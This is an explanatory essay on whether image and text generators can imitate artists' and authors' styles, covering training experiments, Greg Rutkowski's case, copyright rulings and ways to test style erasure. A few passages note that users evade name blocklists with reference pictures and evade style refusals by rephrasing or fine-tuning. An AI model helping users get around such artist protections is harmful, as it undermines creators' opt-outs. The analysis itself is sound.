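### A model trained only on photographs

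In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on photographs, with as little art as they could manage, and then tried to teach it the styles of 17 artists.

The researchers started from a public collection of camera photographs. Some showed tapestries, logos or sculptures, so they dropped every picture whose caption contained a word such as "painting", "sketch" or "cubism", and then used CLIP to drop pictures that matched such terms. About 9.1 million pictures remained. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of them and found art in 71, compared with 315 in 10,000 before the filtering. Sculptures were the largest group, followed by logos and installations, with a few drawings and no paintings.

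At that rate, about 65,000 of the 9.1 million pictures still contain art of some kind. Finding no paintings in a sample of 10,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or about 2,700 paintings in the whole set. That is still very little art for a training set. Ren and colleagues estimate that a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, more than 191 million, contain artwork.

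Ren and colleagues also changed the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures and might therefore carry some information about what a Van Gogh looks like. They instead used BERT, a language model trained only on text. That text may well have described Van Gogh's paintings, but the descriptions weren't paired with images.

As a check, they used textual inversion, which searches for an embedding that makes a model produce pictures like a set of examples. The weights stay the same, so the search can only find something the model can already do. Given Van Gogh's paintings, the search worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the photograph model. This failed search for one painter is good evidence that the model had not learned his style from the art left in its training data, though it doesn't prove that no prompt could have produced it.

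### Adding a style from about 20 paintings

For each artist, Ren and colleagues picked between 9 and 50 paintings, 22 on average, and trained a LoRA adapter on them. Each caption described what the painting shows and ended with "in the style of" and a made-up word. Training shrank the sum

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(x_t, t, C^*) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(x_t, t, C) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t, C) \rVert^2$$

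where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the adapter, $C$ for the plain caption and $C^*$ for the caption with the style phrase. The first part teaches the adapter to produce the paintings when the phrase is present. The second penalises it for changing anything when the phrase is absent, which pushes it to attach the style to the phrase and leave the subjects alone. In a test that restyled existing pictures, the average style score (CSD) was 0.14 without the second part and 0.29 with $w$ set to 50.

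They then had the model make new pictures in each style and compared them with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name. The photograph model with its adapters scored 0.34 for style, and Stable Diffusion scored 0.22. The researchers also showed people three real paintings by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched them better. People chose the photograph model's picture 76.2% of the time. Its pictures followed the prompt somewhat less closely than Stable Diffusion's did.

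Both style scores are below 0.5, the threshold below which Somepalli and colleagues suggested that a style is absent. That threshold may not apply here, because Ren and colleagues averaged each picture's similarity to the artist's individual paintings, which can give lower scores than comparing the picture with one average embedding.

The comparison was also uneven, because one model had just been trained on 22 well-chosen paintings and the other was given only the artist's name. Ren and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both models an adapter. When the models restyled existing pictures, people rated the results about equally. So including millions of artworks in the original training data made little difference once a user trained an adapter.

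The adapters could also be very small. One of rank 1, the smallest possible, scored 0.29 for style, and one of rank 64 scored 0.21. Such small adapters presumably recombine things the model learned from photographs, such as curved edges and flat patches of colour. Ren and colleagues tried to trace which training pictures most influenced particular results. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five all came from the adapter's small set of paintings, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs. The tracing method is approximate, but if a model can learn most elements of a style from ordinary photographs, no developer could remove those elements.

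About 16 of the 17 artists are famous, and the researchers chose paintings that were consistent in colour, brushwork and content, so the training covered one phase of each artist's work. They also trained an adapter on 11 works by a living artist, Alan Kenny, with his permission. He thought that people who knew his art would text him if they saw the generated pictures online. He recognised his way of grading colour across landscapes and shapes, but called the composition weak next to his own, which he plans meticulously. This is one artist's reaction, but it fits the idea that a model can pick up the look of a style without the choices behind it.

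### When the user has only one picture

The photograph model clearly lost one comparison, to a method called StyleAligned. StyleAligned requires no training. It feeds features from a single reference picture into an image model's attention layers while the model makes a new picture. Used with Stable Diffusion 1.4, it scored 0.47 for style, and people preferred its pictures to those of the photograph model and its adapters about 68% of the time.

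StyleAligned did much worse on the photograph model itself, where its score fell to 0.22. A smaller test with five artists included a second method of this kind, StyleID:

| Method | Paintings per artist | Photograph model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 15 on average | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned | 1 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | 1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that methods without fine-tuning rely on what the model has already learned about art. That is probably right, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 had also trained on more than 60 times as many pictures, so some of the gap may be because it is a better model in general. The five artists were Derain, Miró, Klimt, Picasso and Lichtenstein, whose styles it could have learned in its original training. The reference picture may have worked partly by prompting the model to use a style it had already learned.

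Users can also get around name-based rules with reference pictures. In 2022 the online art community DeviantArt launched DreamUp, an image generator built on Stable Diffusion. According to *Creatives Fight Back*, artists could use a form to add their names, aliases and the titles of their works to a list of blocked phrases. Such a list can block prompts that contain "Kelly McKernan", but if a service accepts uploaded pictures, a user can upload one of McKernan's paintings without typing the name. To prevent this, the service would have to compare the uploads, or the generated pictures, with the artist's work.

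### What happened to Greg Rutkowski's style

Greg Rutkowski paints dragons and wizards, and his name was one of the most popular additions to prompts in the early days of Stable Diffusion. He objected publicly, partly because he feared that generated pictures would make his own work hard to find online. After version 2.0 came out in November 2022, users found that his name no longer had the desired effect. Somepalli and colleagues found his style in pictures from version 1.4, but their style score for him was low in version 2.1. The same was true of two other artists, Ruan Jia and Amano. They guessed that the developer, Stability AI, had excluded some of these artists from the training data or removed their styles afterwards.

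Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied at the time that the company had deleted Rutkowski's work, though many accounts repeat that it did. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he said that the company had neither restricted artists' names in prompts nor removed their works from the data. It had replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained. He said that OpenAI's data, unlike LAION's, had included many artists and celebrities. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reports that he gave The Verge a similar explanation.

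Mostaque had a motive for saying this, since users were accusing the company of censorship. Meyer adds that Mostaque was less keen to discuss whether the company wanted to avoid legal action. But the encoder did change, and the independent developer Willison (2022) also gave this as the reason Rutkowski's name had stopped working.

Stability AI did filter out sexual imagery. The description of version 2.1 hosted by Microsoft lists a detector for such images among the steps in preparing the data. The filter may also have removed some art. Stability AI said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that version 2.1 brought back many of the old prompts, and it listed less restrictive filtering among the differences, along with more data and more training. But a nudity filter seems unlikely to have singled out a painter of dragons, and his style was still missing from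 2.1.

The best-supported explanation is therefore that the model lost the connection between Rutkowski's name and his style. His pictures may still have been in the training data, with captions that the new encoder turned into less informative embeddings. If so, his case resembles an accidental erasure of his name, and it is a poor guide to what a model does when it has never trained on an artist's work.

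Mostaque told users who wanted particular artists back to fine-tune the model themselves, and somebody soon did this for Rutkowski. In 2023 Futurism relayed a report that a LoRA adapter for his style was available. So the loss of his name as a working prompt didn't protect him for long. But the adapter doesn't show how hard it would be to teach his style to a model that wasn't trained on his work, because an adapter can also work by reviving what a model already learned. The photograph model is better evidence of how hard that is.

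### Imitating living novelists

For language models, the best evidence compares prompting with further training. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, recruited 28 writers, mostly from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers competed with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at imitating 50 celebrated authors. For each author, the writers and the models got the same instructions: 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style, and an outline of a passage the author had written. They wrote their own versions of the passage in up to 450 words.

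The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained each author's copy to turn the descriptions back into the passages. Since the description supplies most of the content, the model learns largely style. They kept the test passage out of training.

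The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's own passage. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage. The figures for prompting are averages over the three models.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
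| Expert writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The experts chose the model's passage 74% of the time, a little under three times as often as the person's. Chakrabarty and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 8.16 and describe it as an eight-fold preference, which makes it sound larger than it is. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage (2.86) by the odds of choosing the person's (0.35), so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The result is still a large reversal, since the same experts had preferred people's passages to those of the prompted models by more than two to one.

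*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same contest with a smaller group of 131 general readers and reports the majority vote on each pair. By that count, the experts judged the human passage better written in 82.7% of pairs against prompted models, but judged the model's passage better written in 62% of pairs after fine-tuning. For style, they chose the fine-tuned model's passage in 81.1% of pairs. Majority votes exaggerate a lean in either direction, so these figures are consistent with the table. They aren't an independent replication, because the same expert writers took part.

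Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages they had preferred. Several were shaken, and some began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it rather than in the quality of the result. This is close to Hopkins and Riggle's view of style, that a passage can sound like an author without expressing the author's ideals.

Part of the improvement may have come from removing the model's own style. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and clichés partly explained why the prompted passages were detectable. A passage without the usual clichés can seem closer to Margaret Atwood even if it contains little that is specific to her. The fine-tuned passages also benefited from editing by GPT-4o, which corrected grammar and awkward phrasing, and the researchers generated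 new passages when the model copied text or left out part of the outline.

The results varied widely between authors. Readers judged the fine-tuned model's imitations closer in style than the human imitators' 98% of the time for Roxane Gay but only 18% for Tony Tulathimutte. He was the only one of the 30 authors for whom the model did worse than the human writers on style, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that some idiosyncratic voices are hard to imitate. He also had the smallest body of work, two books, though across all 30 authors the amount of training text made no detectable difference.

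The range is weaker evidence about the authors than it looks. The fine-tuned model produced only one passage per author, so one unusually poor passage could account for Tulathimutte's score. Each figure also depends on the three people who imitated that author, and Tulathimutte's imitators may have been good. General readers supplied 63 of the 72 judgments behind each figure, so the range mostly reflects their opinions rather than the experts'.

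The experiment did not test a model that had never trained on the authors. GPT-4o had probably already learned something about most of them, from their books or from what other people had written about them, and fine-tuning may have built on that. The experiment does show that turning a poor imitation into a good one costs little. The median cost was $81 per author, including 100,000 words of output but not the editing needed to turn them into a book. (The next section explains why courts might care about such competition.) The models date from 2024, and newer ones may need less fine-tuning.

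Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that some AI developers have made their models refuse requests for writing "in the style of" particular authors, and that users can get around this by rephrasing. Fine-tuning is another gap, since they trained the 30 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on examples that asked for an author's style by name. A company that refuses such requests in a chat would also have to check its customers' fine-tuning data.

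### Leaving out one artist

If a developer finds every copy of McKernan's paintings and trains a new model without them, prompting it with McKernan's name should produce little that looks like McKernan's work. That would deal with the complaint about prompts more securely than erasure would. But the copies could be hard to find, and some pictures that people have generated with McKernan's name may now be online with the name attached. A model trained on those pictures could learn a second-hand version of the style.

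A model trained without McKernan's work would still have learned from Mucha, Art Nouveau and millions of other artworks. In this respect it would be more like Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a single reference picture worked well, than like the photograph model. Ren and colleagues didn't test an artist whose work was missing from an otherwise normal training set, so we can only guess how well one picture would work for McKernan. But a model that has learned from many similar painters probably needs less help than one that has learned from none.

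A user with more pictures can imitate a style more easily. The photograph model needed about 22 paintings and 1,000 short training steps per artist, and Kenny's style took only 11 works. Most working illustrators have more than that on their websites. If the weights are public, nobody can stop a user from training an adapter for the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse reference pictures and custom training, and can check what people upload.

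Leaving an artist's work out of the training data therefore protects mainly against casual imitation by people who just type the artist's name. That could help McKernan a lot, since those were the clients who seemed to be disappearing. It does much less to stop someone who wants McKernan's style specifically and is willing to collect examples of it.

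## What does copyright law require where style is concerned?

Copyright gives artists rights over particular works, and courts usually refuse to extend them to a style. Under that rule, McKernan can object to a copy of one of McKernan's paintings but not to a new picture that only shares their style. Style can still matter in lawsuits over AI, because it can be part of what makes one picture too similar to another, and because cheap imitations can weaken a developer's defence for having copied an artist's works in training.

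### Ideas and expression

In the United States, copyright covers the way an author expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for anyone to use. Buccafusco's *Copyrighting Style* traces this rule to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book explaining a bookkeeping method. The author could stop people from copying the book but not from using the method. The court added that the copyright in a book on perspective would not cover the drawing method it taught, even if nobody had used that method before. Congress later wrote the rule into the Copyright Act.

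It is hard to say where an idea ends and its expression begins. In 1930 Judge Learned Hand pointed out that anyone can describe a play in more and more general terms, until all that is left is what the play is about. At some point the description becomes too general for one author to own, but he thought nobody could ever fix that point. The same problem arises with styles. "Impressionism" is very general. "Nymphlike women in acid colours, with Art Nouveau outlines" is more specific, and a description that gave the position of every line would specify a single painting.

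Most judges who have ruled directly on the question have held that copyright does not protect style. In 1972 a court said that Picasso could stop people from copying his Cubist picture of three women, but that any artist could paint three women in a Cubist manner. In 2016 a painter complained that Starbucks advertisements had taken the "core" of her work, including its overlapping coloured rays, without closely copying any one picture. The court saw no difference between that core and a style. In 2014 another court refused to compare an artist's pictures as a group with a film. Judge Vince Chhabria took the same view of style in a case about language models, *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Thirteen authors had argued that Meta's Llama model could mimic their writing, and he answered that "style is not copyrightable".

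Buccafusco counts about as many opinions that treat style as expression. But in most of those, the defendant had also imitated a particular work in other ways. The opinion that gives style the most protection may be from a 1987 case about two series of television commercials with the same actress and quite different scripts. The court counted the rapid editing, camera angles, framing, hairstyle and jewellery as expression. But it was still comparing one set of commercials with another, and the plaintiff wasn't claiming to own rapid editing in general.

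### What counted in the Steinberg case

The case lawyers cite most often for protecting style concerns a drawing by Saul Steinberg that appeared on the cover of *The New Yorker* in March 1976. It shows a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, then the Hudson River, then the rest of the world as a few labelled strips. Columbia Pictures advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that shows the view in the opposite direction, across Manhattan and the Atlantic to Moscow. Columbia's art director admitted telling the illustrator to use Steinberg's picture for a more recognisable New York look. Judge Stanton (1987), in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He asked whether an ordinary observer would recognise the poster as taken from the drawing, and identified what the two had in common.

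| Shared feature | How the judge treated it |
|---|---|
| A map of the world from a self-centred local's point of view | An idea, which anyone may use |
| Buildings, cars, pedestrians and water towers | Normal in a street scene, but Columbia had copied Steinberg's way of drawing them |
| A view straight down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues | Part of the strongest similarity, since most cross streets in New York are one-way |
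| Invented buildings with similar ornaments, and the same mistakes in the shadows | Explicable only by copying |
| Sketchy, whimsical drawing | An ingredient of expression, and therefore significant |
| Childlike, spiky lettering | Explicable only by copying |
| A blue band for the sky and a red one for the horizon | Counted, although Columbia called such bands a traditional Japanese technique |
| The magazine's typeface | Outside copyright, but it strengthened the impression of copying |

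Style counted, but it was one factor among several, and the judge gave most weight to the street plan and the buildings. Steinberg had invented the buildings he drew, so a coincidental match was very unlikely.

Stanton also considered posters that came close to copying style alone. Other people had published them, and they showed other places in the manner of Steinberg's New York. Columbia argued that Steinberg had given up his right to complain by tolerating them. Stanton found nothing to show that the posters infringed. He said that at most they derived from Steinberg's idea, and that none was a close copy. In a footnote he cited the earlier ruling about Cubism for the principle that an artist may use another's subject and style without substantially copying that artist's specific expression. If Columbia had commissioned a sketchy, whimsical view of Chicago with different buildings and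 a different layout, Steinberg would probably have lost.

In the same footnote, Stanton addressed the Japanese technique, saying that anyone may copy an original source but not somebody else's copy of it. That rule is workable for an illustrator who had Steinberg's poster on the desk, but it is much harder to apply to an image generator, because its weights hold no record of whether a flowing line came from McKernan or from Mucha.

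Buccafusco thinks Judge Stanton conflated two questions, whether Columbia copied and whether it took too much of what copyright covers. He also objects to the weight Stanton gave Steinberg's recognisable "hallmarks". A judge will know a famous artist's hallmarks, so this reasoning gives famous artists broader rights than an unknown illustrator would get for an equally original drawing. The objection seems right, and it would matter a lot for McKernan, whose style few judges will have seen.

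### Training on an artist's work

Developers copy works when they assemble a training set, whatever the model later produces. In the United States, their main defence is fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on its market. A "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose or character, is more likely to be fair.

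The US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training in May 2025. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup* (2025) quotes the Office's view that training a general model on large and varied data will often be transformative. Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training* notes that the Office nevertheless lists several obstacles to a fair use defence, including market harm, and doesn't recommend a compulsory licence. The Office accepts that copyright does not cover style as such, but argues that imitations of an artist's style can harm the artist's sales even when none closely resembles a particular work, and that judges should consider this harm.

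The report doesn't bind any court. Its status is also a little odd, since it came out a day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and a day before it reportedly fired the head of the Copyright Office. The text includes a promise of a final version with no substantive changes, according to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*.

Chhabria accepted a similar argument, which he called market dilution, in *Kadrey*. A language model can produce huge numbers of competing books. Each may be lawful on its own, but together they can reduce sales of the books the model was trained on. He thought this would often defeat a fair use defence. Meta won anyway because the authors had offered no real evidence that it was happening to them. Two days earlier, another California judge, William Alsup, had rejected the argument in a case against Anthropic. He compared it to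 complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works.

No appeal court has settled this disagreement in either case. Anthropic's case ended in a settlement, and Copyhype (2026) reports that Chhabria refused in July 2026 to let the *Kadrey* plaintiffs appeal early. That appeal would have concerned Meta's downloading of books from pirate sites, not this disagreement.

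Dilution gives style an indirect legal role. Imitating an author's style is not itself infringement, but a large number of imitations may help show that the developer had no right to copy the author's books. The experiment in which readers preferred passages from a cheaply fine-tuned model is closer to the evidence a court would want than anything the *Kadrey* plaintiffs offered, though it measured preferences and not lost sales.

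Erasing one style might not satisfy a judge who accepts the dilution argument, because dilution can come from a whole genre. If a generator lost McKernan's style but kept supplying cheap Art Nouveau book covers, McKernan might lose much the same commissions. Erasure would also come after the copying whose legality is in question.

### Is the model itself a copy?

This question matters because a developer may infringe again each time it distributes a copy of a work, wherever the training happened. In November 2025, an English court and a German court gave seemingly opposite answers a week apart.

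Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England in January 2023, as Milbank's *Getty v. Stability AI* recounts. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. Getty's remaining copyright argument was that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument, finding that the model's weights had changed in response to the photographs but did not store or reproduce them. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point about watermarks in some early outputs. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

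The German case concerned the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, showed that OpenAI's models returned large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though the lyrics were stored only as weights. The decision was open to appeal.

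The facts explain part of the difference. The Munich court considered lyrics that the models could reproduce, whereas the English judge considered a model as a whole, and Getty did not claim that this model held its photographs in the same sense. The US Copyright Office's position could fit both results, because it depends on whether a particular model has retained substantial protected material from a particular work.

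These tests do little to help an artist protect a style. A generator might produce convincing images in McKernan's style without being able to reproduce any of McKernan's pictures. Such a generator would contain no copy of those pictures, even under the Munich court's reasoning.

### McKernan's own lawsuit

McKernan, Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. In the first major ruling, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of the case but allowed the artists to rewrite their complaint. McKernan's copyright claim failed at that stage because McKernan had not registered the paintings with the Copyright Office, which American artists must do before they can sue. The artists also conceded that the pictures Stable Diffusion produces in response to a prompt were unlikely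 to match any particular training image closely. After *Steinberg*, that concession was damaging because it gave up the comparison between two works on which the law depends.

In August 2024 the same court let the central copyright claims in the rewritten complaint continue, including the theory that the model itself contains copies of the artists' work. The National Law Review's *AI Copyright Infringement Suit Proceeds in California District Court* points out that Andersen, who claims copyright in more than 200 works, did not have to identify which ones the developers had used. It adds that the order has limited weight as precedent. At this stage a judge decides only whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true.

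The judge also allowed some of the artists to continue with trademark claims against Midjourney. One was that Midjourney had used their names in a way that implied their endorsement. Another, listed in the 2024 order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, concerned "trade dress", the overall appearance by which buyers recognise who made a product. This is closer to a claim over an individual style than anything in the copyright part of the case. But artists who rely on it have to define the look and show that the public connects it with them, and McKernan's combination of Art Nouveau and science fiction might not pass that test. The artists revised their complaint again in October 2024. The two orders decided only which claims could continue, not whether any of the companies had broken the law.

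Getty is suing Stability separately in the United States over more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026 a judge allowed most of the case to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

### Book covers and car photographs

Robert Santora, a freelance artist, had designed covers for ten novels by Sandra Brown. In June 2025 he sued the publisher Hachette, complaining mainly about the look of its newer covers for her books (Weld (2025), in *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations*). Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* lists similarities he claimed between those covers and his, including a streamlined "look and feel" and the author's name in large sans-serif letters. The firm expected him to have trouble. Copyright doesn't protect large letters or a sleek design on their own, though it might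 protect a specific arrangement of layout, colours and type.

Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed Santora's claims against Hachette because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. AI had little to do with the case, although headlines presented it as an AI case. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) found a single mention of AI in the original complaint, as an example of how Hachette might have made the covers. Hachette said that its own designers made them. The same result would be expected whether a person or a machine did the imitating, because the comparison is between the covers.

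Alcon Entertainment, a film company, did better with a more specific complaint. It alleges that Tesla and Elon Musk used an AI generator to make an image resembling *Blade Runner 2049* for a promotional event after Alcon refused permission to use the film's imagery. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the claim. Alcon could compare a particular image from its film with the one Tesla showed.

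The other dispute about a look concerns photographs of new cars, which EVOX Productions takes for the motor trade. In July 2026 EVOX's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) accused Stability AI and several other companies of infringement over about 104,000 photographs that EVOX says were in Stable Diffusion's training data. Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court in October to dismiss the case. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), they argue that the training was fair use and that EVOX sued too late. On outputs, Stability says that EVOX is trying to own a photographic look made up of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027.

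Stability's argument about the look is weaker than it first appears, because the choices behind a photograph's look are what make it original in law. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company*, Judge Kaplan (2005) considered a beer advertisement that imitated a portrait of a basketball star. He held that copyright in a photograph can cover how it shows its subject, including the angle, the light and the shade. He doubted that anyone could separate idea from expression in a photograph, and preferred to ask how similar the original parts of the two pictures were.

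But the court in Mannion had two pictures to compare. The federal appeals court that covers California has also held, in a case about a photograph of Michael Jordan, that copyright protects a photographer's combination of pose, angle and lighting but not each choice separately. EVOX would therefore need outputs that repeat the combination in particular photographs. If it can only show that Stable Diffusion puts cars on white backgrounds at a familiar height, it will probably lose its claim about the outputs, because there are not many ways to photograph a car for a catalogue. Its claim about training could survive, because that claim doesn't depend on the outputs looking like EVOX's photographs.

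### Should the law protect style?

The main argument for change is that the old rule was based on the assumption that imitation was slow. An illustrator who wanted to work like McKernan had to learn to paint and could take only so many commissions a year, while a generator has neither limit. Yi (2026), in *When Style Becomes Substance*, adds that artists may find their style used for subjects they dislike, and that they have less reason to develop a style if anyone can get it by writing a prompt.

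Yi offers two legal models. One is the protection American law gives buildings, which covers a building's overall form and the arrangement of its elements but excludes standard features such as arches. In the same way, Yi suggests, Van Gogh might have owned his combination of brushwork and colour without owning either one. The analogy falls short because the law protects the design of one building, not an architect's style across all of them. Applied to painting, the same rule would protect the combination of elements within one painting, which copyright already does.

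Yi's other model is the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. In 1988 a court ruled for the singer Bette Midler after Ford used a sound-alike in an advertisement, even though it never used her name or picture. If a voice can identify a person, perhaps a style can too. The right would fit a case where an advertiser wanted people to think McKernan had painted its poster. It fits ordinary imitation less well, because painters learn from each other's styles, while few singers acquire each other's voices. A right broad enough to stop a generator from imitating a style could also stop a student from doing so.

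In *Elements of Style*, Sobel thinks existing copyright law covers more than the slogan that copyright does not protect style suggests. He defines style as a combination of expressive choices, which may qualify for protection together even if none would alone, and he argues that courts sometimes find such combinations across several works. Buccafusco would object to looking across several works, because copyright attaches to each work separately and should not grow as an artist makes more of them.

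Buccafusco's own proposal adopts Goodman's view that style includes what an artist says as well as how the artist says it. A defendant would infringe only by copying both the expressive form of a particular work and its subject. A picture of a subway platform in McKernan's colours would be lawful, but a picture close to one of McKernan's paintings in line, colour and subject would not. This rule fits the outcome in *Steinberg* and would leave most style prompts lawful. Buccafusco intends it to apply whether or not the defendant used AI.

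The main argument against a broader right is that it would restrict other artists. If the law had protected style for as long as it now protects works, the artist's life plus 70 years, Mucha's heirs could have objected to artists who painted in his style, possibly including McKernan, until the end of 2009. The owner of a style would often be whoever had registered it first or could afford a lawyer, and nobody could look up what the style covered before starting a picture.

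Musicians are facing a version of this problem. The producers of a 1989 Jamaican recording have sued over the "dembow" rhythm that underlies much of reggaeton. Copyhype (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims against more than 150 artists, and that Bad Bunny has asked the judge to reconsider or allow an appeal. The producers base their claims on particular recordings, not on a style, and they may still lose. But the case shows how many people can be sued once a feature has become part of a genre.

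Lawmakers could limit a new right over style to imitation by machines, or to services that respond to an artist's name. That would exempt human imitators and fit McKernan's complaint fairly well. In a 2024 report on digital replicas of people, the Copyright Office took artists' concerns seriously but decided not to recommend protecting style for the time being.

### What an order or settlement could ask for

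An artist who won a case, or could settle one, would have to specify what the developer should do. "Unlearn my work" could mean at least three things, and an engineer could do one without making progress on the others.

The developer could delete the works. In the $1.5 billion settlement over Anthropic's use of pirated books, which a judge approved in July 2026, authors and publishers are to receive about $3,100 a title (NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026)). Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to retrain or alter its models. Deleting files mainly means finding every copy, including resized ones and those in backups, and it changes nothing in a finished model. An order that also covered the model would require retraining without the works, or an approximation to that. American courts can order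 the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's models on this ground. But a model retrained without McKernan's paintings could still pick up the style from a user's reference picture or an adapter.

Alternatively, the developer could block outputs that come too close to particular works. Music publishers obtained something like this in January 2025, when Anthropic agreed in court to keep filters that stop its models from reproducing song lyrics. Software can compare each output with a definite list of works before the user sees it, without any change to the weights. For pictures, it is hard to choose a measure of closeness that resembles the legal one. A style score would be a bad choice because it would flag lawful pictures that share the style. One based on Gram matrices would also ignore layout, where Stanton found the strongest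 similarity between the two posters. A filter also works only while the developer controls the service.

Preventing imitation of the style itself is the most ambitious request, and current copyright law gives a court little basis for ordering it. The parties to a settlement can agree to more than a judge could impose, but they would have to decide whether the promise covers only McKernan's name or also descriptions, uploaded paintings and adapters that customers train. Blocking the name is easy, and it is the natural remedy if the complaint is false endorsement. Anything beyond that requires the developer to decide which pictures are in the style, without a list of works to go by, and then to change the model without preventing other users from generating Art Nouveau images. A clumsy erasure could also affect what the model does with the names of illustrators who work in a similar manner,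 and they would have no part in the negotiations.

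## How could anyone show that a style has been removed?

Suppose a developer promised McKernan that its image generator could no longer imitate McKernan's style. The obvious way to check is to ask the model for an image in that style and look at the result. Researchers have automated this check in several ways. Other researchers compare the altered model with one that never learned the style, or look for traces of the erasure in the weights. These tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

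### Recognising the artist

One early way to measure imitation was to test whether a program could identify the artist being imitated. Casper, Guo and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023). They chose 70 living artists, each with more than 100 pictures in the data behind Stable Diffusion, and prompted version 1.5 for "Artwork from" each of them. They then had CLIP match every generated picture to one of 73 labels, which were the 70 artists and three generic labels such as "Digital Artwork". CLIP picked the right artist 81.0% of the time, compared with the 1.4% expected from random guessing.

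The control is the most useful part of this experiment for testing an erasure. Casper and colleagues repeated the experiment with 70 names from a random name generator, which stood in for artists the model had never trained on. CLIP still matched six of the 70 pictures (8.6%) to the right name. A name may suggest a nationality or a period, and the model can reflect some of that in the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also processes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, so it shares some associations with the CLIP model used to match the pictures. A successful erasure should therefore lower the score on this test to about 9% rather than to zero.

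Their second experiment used real art. For each of 70 artists, they compared the top image search result with ten imitations of that artist and 690 imitations of the others. For 63 artists, the real picture was significantly closer to the imitations of its own artist. But when they assigned the real pictures to artists at random, about 16 of the 70 still passed, whereas a well-calibrated test would have passed almost none. This is probably because the ten imitations of an artist resemble each other, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

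Casper and colleagues wanted courts to consider what a model can imitate as well as what it trained on. Erasure researchers also test what a model can imitate, but they do it to show that a style is gone. They count the style as removed when a classifier no longer recognizes it in the model's images. This only works if the classifier could recognize the artist's style in the first place. Shi and colleagues, who erased both Van Gogh and McKernan, used the language model GPT-5 to classify the style of each picture. If GPT-5 recognizes Van Gogh's style much more reliably than McKernan's, the McKernan erasure could look more successful regardless of how the model had changed. It would be safer to check first that GPT-5 can recognize real paintings by McKernan.

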